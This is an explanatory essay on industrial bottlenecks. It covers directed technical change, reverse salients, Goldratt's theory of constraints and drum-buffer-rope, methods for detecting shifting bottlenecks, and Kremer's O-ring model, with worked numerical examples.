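Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change puts a version of this argument into mathematics and provides a reply to Salter. Salter's mill owner is indifferent between two inventions that save the same amount of money, but research may not offer equal savings. If a year's research can cut the use of any one input by 10 percent, it saves the most money on the input with the highest total cost. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu 2014) connects the theory with economists' work on induced innovation in the 1960s.

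Suppose an inventor's reward is proportional to total spending on the input that the invention improves. Spending is price times quantity, so scarcity has two opposite effects. A scarce input has a higher price, which makes each unit of improvement worth more (the price effect). But there is less of it to improve, so the invention has a smaller market (the market-size effect). For a CES function with equal weights, the reward for improving input 1 relative to input 2 is

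(x₁/x₂)^(−1/σ) × (x₁/x₂) = (x₁/x₂)^(1 − 1/σ)

where x₁ and x₂ are the effective amounts of the inputs, meaning their quantities multiplied by their productivity. The first term is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. The final exponent is the ρ of the CES formula. If it is negative, which means that σ is below one, the scarcer input offers the larger reward. If σ is above one, the more plentiful input does. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel out.

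Suppose one input is four times as plentiful as the other.

| σ | Price of the scarce input relative to the plentiful one | Its relative quantity | Relative reward for improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Spinning and weaving are complements, since weavers cannot make cloth without yarn. When yarn is scarce, weavers pay a lot for more of it, so an inventor can profit by improving spinning. Petrol and electric cars are closer to substitutes. If electric cars are rare, buyers will not pay much extra for one because they can drive a petrol car instead. An inventor may therefore earn more from a better petrol engine, which has many more buyers.

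With complements, research also tends to correct the imbalance that attracted it. At σ = 0.5, inventors who make the scarce input four times as productive bring the relative reward down to 1, and any further progress makes the other input the better target. Rosenberg mentions such a sequence in the English cotton industry. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving and created a need for faster spinning. New spinning machines then produced more yarn than weavers could handle, which eventually led to Edmund Cartwright's power loom. With substitutes, improving the plentiful input makes further work on it even more rewarding. Research can then stay on the same input for a long time, unless good ideas for improving it become harder to find.

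Acemoglu's theory is less specific than Rosenberg's about what inventors work on. It can explain why they try to save labour or energy, but a machine builder has to examine the lathe to know whether to strengthen its bed or its gears. The two accounts may also disagree about causes. *The direction of technological change*, a 2012 Brazilian commentary on Rosenberg's paper, takes him to mean that prices may result from the direction of technical change. In Acemoglu's theory, prices help to determine that direction, though they also respond to it.

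### Hindsight and unsolved problems

Historians usually identify reverse salients after someone has corrected them. For any successful invention, it is easy to find a component it improved and say that this component was holding everything back. Rosenberg conceded that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. His choice of examples also favours his argument, because he describes focusing devices as pointing to problems that society could solve at the time. Shields notes that in a 1987 essay Hughes blamed the stalling of nuclear power partly on hard-to-correct reverse salients, without specifying them.

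Shields proposes four conditions as a partial remedy. The system must be expanding, and people able to fix the obstacle must have identified it. The obstacle must also block an important goal that the system cannot reach another way, and it must be specific to that system. Historians can check the second condition against records from the time. Henry Bessemer, for example, wrote in his autobiography that he began to work on stronger metal because ordinary cast iron was unsafe for a powerful gun he had designed. He tested the gun in France around 22 December 1854, and his patent for improvements in making iron and steel is dated 10 January 1855. These dates fit his account well, but the evidence for his motive is still what he wrote decades later.

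Dedehayir and Mäkinen studied reverse salients in personal computers by tracking the performance gap between the leading and lagging parts over time. An analyst could do this before anyone knew which part would improve next. But a component can be far behind without limiting anything, so the analyst also needs evidence of what users wanted to do and could not. Statistical tests of whether invention follows scarcity avoid some of the selection bias in historical cases because they can include shortages that nobody solved.

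Some obvious bottlenecks also resist years of work. In the sixteenth century, armourers tried to make armour that could stop bullets, but nobody could make plate that was both thick enough and light enough to wear. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces. By the middle of the seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore leather jerkins. Rosenberg thought that many of the visible problems in farming also had to wait, in this case for agricultural colleges and sciences such as genetics, because farmers lacked the training to solve them.

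These failures are consistent with the claim that bottlenecks attract inventors, but they limit what anyone can predict from it. An imbalance raises the reward for a solution without making the solution easier to find. In the example with σ = 0.5, improving the scarce input is worth four times as much as improving the plentiful one. But if a year's work on the scarce input is only a tenth as likely to succeed, a sensible inventor will work on the plentiful input instead. Other inventors may still work on the scarce input and fail for decades.

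In 1985, Hughes's example of a current reverse salient was the disposal of waste from nuclear power stations. The United States still has no permanent repository for their spent fuel. Power companies have kept their reactors running by storing it on site, so the waste has not been a bottleneck in the strict sense of limiting current electricity output. Disposal is also only partly an engineering problem, because local residents and politicians have to accept a repository.

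## Goldratt's theory of constraints

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist, thought most factories could get far more out of their existing bottleneck, whereas Rosenberg's machine builders dealt with a bottleneck by inventing something. *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007) traces Goldratt's method to the late 1970s, when a neighbour who made chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling. Goldratt wrote a program that tripled the plant's output, and in 1980 he introduced it to industry as scheduling software.

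The schedules kept some machines busy and left others idle for part of the day. Most American plants judged workers by how busy they were, so some workers ignored the schedules and made parts that nobody needed yet. Goldratt and Jeff Cox wrote *The Goal* (1984) largely to explain to such workers why idle machines made sense. The book, a novel about a manager who saves his factory, became a business best-seller.

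Goldratt held that any plant has very few constraints, or bottlenecks. An hour lost at a constraint reduces the output of the whole plant, while saving time anywhere else adds nothing to it. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) applies this to investment. In its example, three departments in sequence can make 100, 75 and 110 units a week, and each unit earns $100. Spending $100,000 on the slowest department would let it make 25 more units a week and save $20,000 a year in labour. Its manager counts only the labour savings and expects to recover the money in five years. The plant also gains $130,000 a year from the extra units, so it recovers the money in eight or nine months.

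### The five focusing steps

Goldratt turned the principle into a routine for managers:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to exploit it, which means getting the most out of it as it is.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity.
5. If the constraint has moved, go back to the first step, and don't let inertia become the new constraint.

Goldratt illustrated the routine with a plant that makes two products, P and Q. *Using spreadsheet optimisation facilities as a decision aid* (Mabin, 1995) gives the figures. P sells for $90 and contains $45 of materials, so it earns $45. Q sells for $100, contains $40 of materials and earns $60. He called these earnings throughput. Customers want 100 P and 50 Q a week, and wages and overheads come to $6,000 whatever the plant makes.

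| Machine | Minutes per P | Minutes per Q | Minutes needed to meet demand | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 1,750 | 2,400 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 1,250 | 2,400 |

Machine B is the constraint. To exploit it, the manager has to decide which product gets its time. P earns $3 for each minute on B, while Q earns only $2, even though Q has the higher price, cheaper materials, larger margin and shorter total machine time.

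| | P made | Q made | Throughput | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q first | 60 | 50 | $5,700 | −$300 |
| P first | 100 | 30 | $6,300 | $300 |
| P first, with 3,000 minutes on B | 100 | 50 | $7,500 | $1,500 |

*A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, an online handbook, also calculates a loss of $300 when Q comes first. It then considers a process change that saves a minute on B for every unit but adds two minutes on C. The change raises profit from $300 to $540, because C has time to spare and the minutes saved on B are enough to make four more Q a week. An engineer who counted total machine time would reject the change because it adds a net minute per unit.

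Subordinating the other machines means letting them stand idle at times. When the plant makes P first, it needs machine A for only 1,800 of the 2,400 minutes available each week. If the operator runs A all week anyway, unfinished parts pile up in front of B. Goldratt blamed the accounting systems that rewarded such work, and in 1983 he called cost accounting "public enemy number one to productivity".

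The manager can then elevate B by buying more machine time. Each extra minute is worth $2 until B has 3,000 minutes, at which point the number of customers becomes the constraint. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, considers this the likely end point for any firm that keeps removing its internal bottlenecks.

The warning about inertia concerns rules that made sense under the old constraint. Suppose the plant triples B's capacity and can sell all it makes of both products. Machine A becomes the constraint. P still earns $3 a minute there, but Q now earns $6, a reversal the handbook also points out. A sales manager who keeps putting P first will fill the week with 160 P and earn $7,200, while making only Q would earn $14,400. The old rule therefore halves the firm's possible throughput, and looking for an overloaded machine would not uncover the rule.

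### Drum, buffer and rope

Goldratt's method for scheduling daily work is called drum-buffer-rope. The constraint is the drum, and its schedule sets the pace of the plant. The rope is a rule for releasing new material only as fast as the constraint uses it. The buffer is the time between material's release into the plant and its scheduled turn at the constraint.

Suppose the constraint is a furnace that treats 10 batches a day. Each batch needs a day of work before the furnace, and the manager chooses a three-day buffer. Material for Thursday's batches enters the plant on Monday and normally waits two days at the furnace, so a breakdown earlier in the line stops the furnace only if it lasts more than two days. The buffer also means that about 30 batches are always on their way to the furnace or waiting in front of it. A five-day buffer would give more protection, but it would raise the stock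 to 50 batches and delay every order by two more days.

The buffer works only if the earlier machines have spare capacity. If they can process 12 batches a day, they clear the backlog from a two-day breakdown in ten days, but if they can process only 10, they never catch up. Managers also use the buffer to spot delays early. If Thursday's batches haven't reached it by Wednesday, someone looks for them, and if the same machine keeps causing the delay, it is probably the next one to improve.

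Goldratt and his co-author Robert Fox compared a plant to a column of marching soldiers, with a rope from the slowest man to the man in front. The rope keeps the column from spreading out ahead of the slowest man. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, points out that if a soldier farther back twists an ankle and becomes even slower, he and everyone after him fall behind, because the rope doesn't reach them. In a factory, unfinished work would pile up. Trietsch would instead tie the front soldier to the last one, which limits the total amount of work in the plant without the manager needing to know where the bottleneck is.

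In *Critical Chain* (1997), Goldratt applied buffers to projects. When people estimate how long a task will take, they usually give a figure they are 90 or 95 percent sure of meeting. Goldratt proposed using estimates they had an even chance of meeting, which are roughly half as long, and adding one shared buffer at the end of the project. A project that would have taken 40 days becomes 20 days of tasks and a 10-day buffer. Critics replied that a buffer half as long as the tasks may be much longer than necessary.

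### Where the simple ranking fails

Ranking products by what they earn per minute of the constraint is a shortcut for a problem that linear programming solves in full. For P and Q, Mabin's linear programming spreadsheet gives the same plan as the ranking, 100 P and 30 Q, and the same $2 value for an extra minute on B (B's shadow price). It also gives information that the ranking does not, such as the value of one more customer for P, which is only $15 because the extra P takes time on B that would have made half a Q.

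Luebbe and Finch compared the methods in 1992 and thought Goldratt's was more specific, since it calculates a figure for every product per minute of the constraint's time. Gerhard Plenert argued in *Optimizing theory of constraints when multiple constrained resources exist* (1993) that Goldratt's method fails when several resources are short at once. Hsu and Chung show how this happens in *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems* (1998), using a modified version of one of Plenert's examples. A plant makes four products on seven machines, each available for 2,400 minutes. Machine B is the most overloaded, so the method ranks the products by earnings per minute on B.

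| Product | Earns | Earns per minute on B | Weekly demand | Plan from the ranking | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $80 | $16 | 70 | 70 | 50.7 |
| T | $50 | $10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| S | $60 | $6 | 60 | 60 | 38.2 |
| U | $30 | $2 | 150 | 80 | 101 |

The plan from the ranking is impossible because it needs 500 minutes more than machine A has and 550 more than machine D has. If a manager followed the ranking anyway and stopped when one machine had no time left, the plant would make 70 R, 50 T and 50 S and earn $11,100, compared with $11,873 under the best plan. Machine B, which the ranking was supposed to exploit, would be idle more than half the time. The best plan makes less of the top-ranked product, R, because each unit takes 20 minutes on machine A, and it makes more of the lowest-ranked product, U.

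Hsu and Chung corrected the procedure by applying it repeatedly. After dealing with the first constraint, the planner looks for the next overloaded machine and recalculates what each product earns there, allowing for the resulting changes at the first. In their test, each round's result matched that of a version of the simplex method, so the planner is in effect doing linear programming by hand.

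Linhares (2009) showed in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision* that the ranking can fail even with a single constraint if the plant has to make whole units. Suppose a machine has 100 hours. One product earns 66 in 60 hours, and another earns 50 in 50 hours. The first earns more per hour, but the plant can make only one and wastes the remaining 40 hours. Making two of the second uses all 100 hours and earns 100. This problem matters for a shipyard but hardly at all for a plant that makes thousands of bolts.

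Cheng and Balakrishnan (2000) modified Luebbe and Finch's example and concluded that linear programming was preferable to the ranking. Mabin would use both. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, but people who use it tend to accept those limits, whereas Goldratt's routine makes them ask how to remove the limit. The routine also allows for breakdowns and delays that a standard linear programme leaves out.

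### Should the constraint stay in one place?

Trietsch sees a contradiction in Goldratt's method. Each time a manager elevates the constraint, its capacity comes closer to that of the other machines, so a plant that repeats the five steps becomes more balanced. Yet drum-buffer-rope needs one constraint that does not move, and Goldratt argued against balanced plants.

Trietsch proposes using cost to determine how often each resource should be the bottleneck. Suppose one department accounts for $1 million of a plant worth $2.5 million, so expanding it by 1 percent costs $10,000. If the department is always the bottleneck, the plant's output rises by 1 percent, which is worth $25,000. If it is the bottleneck only 40 percent of the time, the average gain is $10,000 and the investment just breaks even. More generally, expanding a resource pays as long as the share of the time that it is the bottleneck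 is greater than its share of the plant's value. The more expensive a machine is, the more often it should therefore be the bottleneck, though no machine should be the bottleneck all the time.

He also doubts that it is worth keeping a constraint busy every minute. In a simple queueing model, jobs arrive at random, on average as fast as the machine can process them, and the plant allows at most K jobs at the machine. The machine is then busy for a fraction of the time equal to

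K/(K + 1)

A limit of 99 jobs keeps it busy 99 percent of the time. Raising that to 99.9 percent takes a limit of 999.

Goldratt's defenders can answer that the earlier machines are meant to have spare capacity. If jobs can arrive r times as fast as the constraint works, the fraction becomes

1 − (r − 1)/(r^(K+1) − 1)

If the earlier machines have 20 percent more capacity than the constraint, r is 1.2, and a limit of only 19 jobs keeps the constraint busy 99.5 percent of the time. Adding spare capacity is a good solution when the earlier machines are cheap, but Trietsch's rule is the better guide when they cost as much as the constraint, because the spare capacity is then expensive.

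A more practical defence is that a plant is easier to run when its constraint is in a known place. Watson and colleagues write that managers can control a whole system through a few such points. Managers can schedule one machine carefully and put the buffer in front of it. Trietsch's calculation leaves out this benefit. The two sides are also closer than Trietsch's tone suggests. Under his rule, a furnace that accounts for 95 percent of the plant's value is the constraint about 95 percent of the time. They disagree most about plants whose machines all cost roughly the same.

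### What adopters reported

Mabin and Balderstone (2003), in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, analysed more than 80 applications, mainly in manufacturing. Watson and colleagues list average results from the pair's earlier review, published in 2000:

| | Number of cases | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to delivery | 32 | −70% |
| Manufacturing cycle time | 14 | −65% |
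| Inventory | 32 | −49% |
| Throughput or revenue | 22 | +63% |
| Meeting due dates | 13 | +44% |

The figure for throughput leaves out Lucent Technologies, which reported a rise of 600 percent.

These averages come from published successes, so they are weak evidence of what a typical firm should expect. Some implementations failed, although Mabin and Balderstone found no reports of failure in an extensive search. Several plants had trouble with Goldratt's early software, and M&M Mars sued the company that sold it after an installation failed. Firms that gain nothing have little reason to publish. Firms that do publish may also have started in a crisis, when almost any serious attention to scheduling would have helped. In a 2003 census of American manufacturers, fewer than 5 percent of plants used the theory of constraints to guide their improvements, and only one of those 42 plants reported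 that it had completed the change.

Simulations avoid the problem of selective reporting, because a researcher can simulate the same plant under two methods. Several compared Goldratt's method with just-in-time production, in which each workstation makes only what the next one needs. Two found that Goldratt's method gave more output with less inventory, and a third found the opposite. A fourth found that Goldratt's method did better when inventories were small, but that just-in-time produced more once there was enough stock to absorb variation. Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Goldratt, attribute the conflicting results to differences in how researchers applied his method, and concede that it is unclear whether the two methods differ in practice.

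## Bottlenecks that move from hour to hour

Goldratt's routine begins with finding the constraint, which is useful only if the constraint stays in place for a while, and in many plants it moves. When a machine breaks down or a batch takes longer than usual, a station that normally has time to spare can hold up the whole plant for an hour. A bottleneck that moves because of random variation, rather than investment or a change of product, is called a wandering bottleneck.

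### Three stations in a row

In the earlier example, two machines each make 8 or 12 units with equal chance, and the line has no room to store parts between them. Suppose the line has a third machine of the same kind, and good and bad spells last a day. The line then makes 12 only when all three machines have a good day, which happens one day in eight. Otherwise it makes 8, so its average falls from 9 to 8.5.

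On three days in eight, exactly one station has a bad day and is the bottleneck, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. On half the days, two or three stations have a bad day together, and fixing only one of them would not help.

If the owner makes one station reach 12 every day, output rises only on the one day in eight when that station alone would have held back the line, so the average rises from 8.5 to 9. Improving a second station in the same way raises the average to 10, and improving the last raises it to 12. Each improvement adds the same capacity, but the gains are 0.5, 1 and 2 units a day, so an owner who judged the programme by its first result might well cancel it.

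### Buffers and queues

Storage space lets a station build up stock on its good days, which the next station can use when the first has a bad one. For a line of two such stations with room for 4k parts between them, average output is

10 − 1/(k + 1)

Room for 4 parts raises the average from 9 to 9.5, room for 16 raises it to 9.8, and room for 36 raises it to 9.9. No amount of storage raises it above 10, which is each station's own average.

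Buffers also slow the bottleneck's movement, because when a station breaks down, the next one can keep running until the stock between them runs out. In a blog post, *About Shifting Bottlenecks*, the production engineer Christoph Roser writes that he has seen a bottleneck pass through three processes in less than a minute.

In a plant where jobs arrive at random, variation shows up as waiting. Let u be a machine's utilisation, the share of time it is busy. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, random processing times and unlimited room to wait, a job's average wait is

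u/(1 − u)

times the average processing time. At 80 percent utilisation a job waits for 4 processing times, at 90 percent for 9, at 95 percent for 19 and at 99 percent for 99. The wait rises so steeply because a machine can work off a backlog only in its spare time. A machine that is normally busy 95 percent of the time takes four times as long to clear ten extra jobs as one that is busy 80 percent of the time. Small differences in utilisation therefore matter a great deal in a busy plant, and so does bad luck.

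### What makes the bottleneck move

Lawrence and Buss (1994), in *Shifting Production Bottlenecks*, used a queueing model to show that some movement is inevitable wherever production is random. They defined the bottleneck as the work centre with the longest queue, and measured how much of the time each one holds that position. They also proposed a single number for how much a bottleneck moves. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, use it in the form

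β = 1 − cv/√n

where n is the number of machines and cv is the standard deviation of their shares of bottleneck time divided by the mean share. If one machine is always the bottleneck, β is 0. If all are equally likely to be, it is 1.

Managers usually respond to a backlog with overtime, extra workers or rush orders, which disrupt other work centres. In simulations, Lawrence and Buss found that several common policies for coping with a moving bottleneck made it move more, while adding capacity at the other work centres reduced the movement.

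A plant with two machines shows why. In the simplest model, a lathe with utilisation u₁ has more jobs than a drill with utilisation u₂ for a share of the time equal to

u₁(1 − u₂)/(1 − u₁u₂)

| | Lathe busy | Drill busy | Lathe has more jobs | Drill has more jobs | Average jobs in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 80% | 64% | 29% | 13 |
| Drill made a third faster | 90% | 60% | 78% | 13% | 10.5 |
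| Lathe made an eighth faster | 80% | 80% | 44% | 44% | 8 |

(The two are level for the rest of the time.) Speeding up the drill keeps the bottleneck at the lathe more often. Speeding up the lathe, the main bottleneck, removes the difference between the machines, so the bottleneck moves freely between them. But it also leaves the fewest jobs waiting, and it takes a smaller improvement. A manager who follows Goldratt's advice to add capacity at the constraint should therefore expect the bottleneck to move more, and may still have a better plant.

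### Finding the bottleneck of the moment

The longest queue is a poor guide to the bottleneck in a plant that has little room for queues, or where so many parts are supplied that every queue before the bottleneck is full. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, who worked at a Toyota research laboratory, proposed instead measuring how long each machine runs without waiting.

In the active period method, a machine counts as active whenever it could be making other machines wait, which includes time spent working, under repair or having its tools changed. It is inactive when it is waiting for parts, or for space to put finished ones. At any moment, the machine with the longest uninterrupted active period is the momentary bottleneck, because nothing is holding up a machine that never waits, and so it is probably holding up the others.

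Suppose a saw is active from 9:00 to 9:40, a drill from 9:10 to 9:25 and a press from 9:30 to 10:20. The saw is the sole bottleneck until 9:30, because its 40 minutes are longer than the drill's 15. The bottleneck shifts to the press, which is active for 50 minutes, while both machines are active from 9:30 to 9:40. After that, the press is the sole bottleneck. An engineer watching live at 9:35 would still identify the saw as the bottleneck, since nobody yet knows how long the press will run.

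The method needs only a record of when each machine was active, but the record has to be detailed. Roser, Subramaniyan and colleagues (2021) suggest in *An Enhanced Data-Driven Algorithm for Shifting Bottleneck Detection* that if readings are taken at fixed intervals, the interval should be shorter than the time a machine takes to process one part. Otherwise a short wait can fall between two readings, making two active periods look like one.

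Roser and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated line of four machines. The third machine in the line was busy 88 percent of the time, and the other three were busy 80 percent. It was the bottleneck 62 percent of the time, either alone or while the bottleneck was shifting between machines. The bottleneck was therefore entirely at other machines more than a third of the time, and β for the line was 0.74. In a simulated plant with seven machines, where one was the bottleneck 82 percent of the time, β was 0.46.

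The active period method also gave steadier results than measuring queue lengths. Over 100,000 simulated seconds on the four-machine line, the active period method detected 16,000 bottleneck shifts, while queue lengths indicated 27,000. The difference matters to a manager who sends workers to each new bottleneck, because the workers produce nothing on the way.

### Testing the methods against each other

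Choosing the machine with the highest utilisation is another way to find the bottleneck, but it can give a different answer from measuring active periods. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003), in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems*, compared the methods on a simulated line in which three automated vehicles carried parts between three machines. One machine was busy 80 percent of the time and the vehicles only 66 percent, so utilisation identified the machine as the bottleneck, while active periods identified the vehicles. Waiting times were no help because the buffers were almost always empty.

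They then checked by improving each part of the line in turn. The line originally made one part every 80.5 seconds. Cutting the busiest machine's time per part by a third reduced this only to 79.5 seconds, a change within the margin of error. Doubling the speed of the vehicles reduced it to 69.5 seconds. The vehicles travelled a fixed route and could not overtake, so they limited output even though they spent a third of their time waiting. This is a good test because it measures the effect of each improvement directly, but the researchers were testing their own method on one line.

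Roser and Nakano (2015), in *A Quantitative Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods in Manufacturing Systems*, widened the comparison to methods based on cycle times, utilisation, queues, and patterns of blocked and waiting machines. They also included the "bottleneck walk", in which someone walks along the line and notes which machines are waiting and how full the buffers are. They tested the methods on two systems, one that changed once, halfway through the run, and another that varied in many ways at once. Roser and colleagues later cited this comparison as evidence that the active period method is very accurate even when the bottleneck moves.

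Thürer, Ma and colleagues, including Roser, reached a more mixed conclusion in *Bottleneck Detection in High-variety Make-to-Order Shops with Complex Routings*. They simulated a shop with seven stations that made varied products to order, with each job needing one to seven operations. In some versions jobs visited stations in any order, and in others they all moved in the same general direction. The researchers created a bottleneck by making the other six stations 10, 15 or 20 percent quicker per job, and moved it to a randomly chosen station every 50 or 100 jobs.

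The researchers had slowed one station, but random queues meant it was not always the bottleneck. They therefore judged each method by cutting processing time by 5 percent at whichever station it picked and measuring how long jobs took and how many were late, rather than by counting how often it picked the slowed station.

Each of the five methods picked a station by a different measure: the highest recent utilisation, the most work in its queue, the most work including jobs still on their way, the longest active period, or the steadiest flow of departing jobs. The table gives results for a bottleneck that moved every 50 jobs. In the uncrowded shop, jobs could take any route, queues had no limit and the bottleneck was strong. In the crowded shop, jobs moved in one direction, queues held at most 15 jobs and the stations were more evenly loaded.

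| Method | Average time per job, uncrowded shop | Changes of detected bottleneck per 100 time units, uncrowded shop | Average time per job, crowded shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (last 30 time units) | 17.0 | 123 | 31.7 |
| Work in the queue | 17.2 | 61 | 42.1 |
| Work in the queue and on its way | 17.1 | 48 | 64.6 |
| Active period | 17.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| Steadiest departures | 18.5 | 35 | 62.4 |

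Utilisation did best or nearly best in both shops, but it changed the bottleneck so often that the extra capacity moved more than once in the time an operation takes, about one time unit. The researchers moved the bottleneck only three or four times per 100 time units, which is close to the 5 changes found by the active period method. Thürer and colleagues consider active periods the better overall choice in practice. Their view is convincing for the uncrowded shop, where jobs took only about 3 percent longer than with utilisation, even though the simulation moved capacity instantly and at no cost. In the crowded shop jobs took 18 percent longer, so a manager who can switch workers quickly might prefer utilisation.

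The methods based on workload failed in the crowded shop because they concentrated the extra capacity at the station where most jobs entered. Jobs piled up there when later queues were full, so adding capacity sent still more work into the congestion. Choosing the station with the steadiest departures did badly because slower stations had more variable processing times, so this method tended to pick stations that were not the bottleneck.

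Thürer and colleagues also found a weakness in the active period method. If queues have no limit and a slow station follows a faster one, the faster station starts work earlier and can have the longer active period, even though speeding it up would only lengthen the queue at the slow one. This may explain why, oddly, the first machine in the four-machine line was the bottleneck 33 percent of the time and the last only 23 percent, although both were busy 80 percent of the time. Roser and colleagues concluded that the first machine was more worth improving. But by the waiting-time formula, parts wait equally long on average at both machines, and the same improvement to either would shorten a part's time in the line by the same amount.

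### Where to keep spare capacity

A bottleneck moves around most when every station has the same capacity. The three-station line is balanced and averages 8.5 units a day. If two of its stations can always make 12, the line averages 10, and the third station is the bottleneck whenever output is low. The owner then knows where to put the best operator and which machine to repair first. Lawrence and Buss (1995) add that trying to control bottlenecks by balancing production usually costs more than it gains.

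Thürer, Qu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deconstructing Bottleneck Shiftiness* that researchers had mostly assumed that performance improves when the bottleneck moves less. This is difficult to test because the spare capacity that keeps a bottleneck in place also lowers utilisation, which shortens queues whether or not the bottleneck moves. They therefore simulated the same line with the bottleneck at different positions. When managers limited how much work entered the line, performance was better the closer the bottleneck was to the start, so a shift in that direction would probably help.

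A moving bottleneck is a more serious problem for a plant that uses drum-buffer-rope, because its rule for releasing work depends on knowing the constraint. In *Bottleneck-Oriented Order Release with Shifting Bottlenecks*, Thürer and Stevenson simulated a seven-station line whose managers always assumed that the fourth station was the bottleneck. The mistake did almost no harm when the real bottleneck was earlier in the line, because the limit on work in progress still covered the jobs waiting there. Performance suffered when the real bottleneck was later in the line, as Trietsch's objection about the soldier behind the slowest man would suggest. The main bottleneck stayed at one station throughout each run, so this result applies to a lasting mistake more than to a shift of an hour or two.

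A manager who reserves spare capacity for machines other than the chosen constraint still has to decide which ones should have it. Fredendall, Patterson and Craighead found in a simulated manufacturing cell that where the spare capacity was placed among those machines had no practical effect on the average time a job took. This suggests the manager can add it wherever it is cheapest, though Thürer and Stevenson's result is a reason to favour stations after the constraint in a plant that uses drum-buffer-rope.

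## O-ring production

A slow machine limits how many units a factory makes, while a careless worker can spoil units that everyone else has made well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model of production around such mistakes. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but was destroyed because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold.

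### When qualities multiply

Kremer measures a worker's skill at a task by q, the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 may mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5 percent of its value. If mistakes are independent, a process with n tasks has an expected output of

y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly. (The full formula also includes capital.) Take ten tasks, each with a quality of 0.9.

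| Tasks made perfect | Output, as a share of the maximum | Gain from perfecting one more task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 4 points |
| 1 | 39% | 4 points |
| 5 | 59% | 7 points |
| 9 | 90% | 10 points |

Under fixed proportions, only improving the bottleneck raises output. In this example, perfecting any task raises output by 11 percent, which adds more output when the other tasks are already done well, so in a sense every imperfect task is a bottleneck. The reason output is capped also differs. When inputs are complements (σ below one), a scarce input caps output even if the other inputs grow without limit. In Kremer's formula, output would keep growing if the other qualities could, but no quality can exceed one, so a single task at 0.5 limits output to half of the maximum.

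The model has fixed proportions in the number of workers. Each task takes one worker, so a restaurant cannot replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

### Why skilled workers end up together

Suppose a product has two tasks, and four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. For any two skill levels a and b, the difference is

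a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)²

which is never negative. More generally, a small increase in one worker's skill adds output in proportion to the product of all the other workers' skills. The firm with the best staff therefore bids the most for the next good worker, and in equilibrium each firm employs people of equal skill.

Wages follow from this. A firm whose workers all have skill q makes nBqⁿ. Competition leaves no profit, so without capital each of the n workers earns

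w = Bqⁿ

The slope of this wage, nBqⁿ⁻¹, equals what the firm would gain from one slightly better worker, so no firm has a reason to change its staff. A worker with a skill of 0.95 is less than 6 percent better than one with 0.9, but earns 72 percent more if the product has ten tasks and 18 percent more if it has three, so the most skilled workers tend to make the most complicated products. Capital widens the gap because firms give more equipment to workers who waste less of it. If c is capital's share of output, the wage's exponent rises from n to n/(1 − c). With c at one third and ten tasks, the better worker earns 125 percent more.

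Kremer used the model to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. In the early twentieth century, one cotton worker in New England did as much work as 2.3 German workers or nearly 6 Indian ones, using the same equipment. The model also fits the fact that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. Kremer accepted that these facts could have other causes, such as pressure for fair pay within a firm, and thought they supported the model only when taken together.

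A bottleneck does extra damage in this model because it discourages people from investing in other skills. If quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 percent, and so does the reward for skill in every other task. The missing skills earn high returns, but that may not help if the weak input is a public service such as the police or the electricity supply. Some firms get around a bottleneck by making the input themselves. McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import it.

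### Goods used to make other goods

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, combined complementary inputs with a feedback between industries. Cheaper electricity lowers the cost of construction, which lowers the cost of building power stations. If intermediate goods (goods used up in making other goods) account for a share m of the value of production, the feedback multiplies an initial gain by

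1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

Capital has a similar effect, since higher output pays for more machines. The two together give a multiplier of

1/((1 − c)(1 − m))

Jones sets c to one third and m to one half, which gives a multiplier of 3, compared with 1.5 without intermediate goods. The multiplier is an exponent, so doubling productivity in every industry multiplies output by 2³ = 8 instead of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8. He gives the example of thieves who take half of everything. They take half the steel, then half the cars made from the remaining steel, then half the pizzas that the cars deliver.

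Complementarity matters less than Jones's weakest-link metaphor suggests, because an economy can move people and machines to the weak link. Suppose a product needs one each of 100 parts, and 100 equally productive workers make one part each. If productivity in making one part falls to a quarter of its former level and everyone stays put, output falls by 75 percent. If workers can move, the weak part gets four times as much labour as any other, and output falls only about 3 percent, to 100/103 of its former level.

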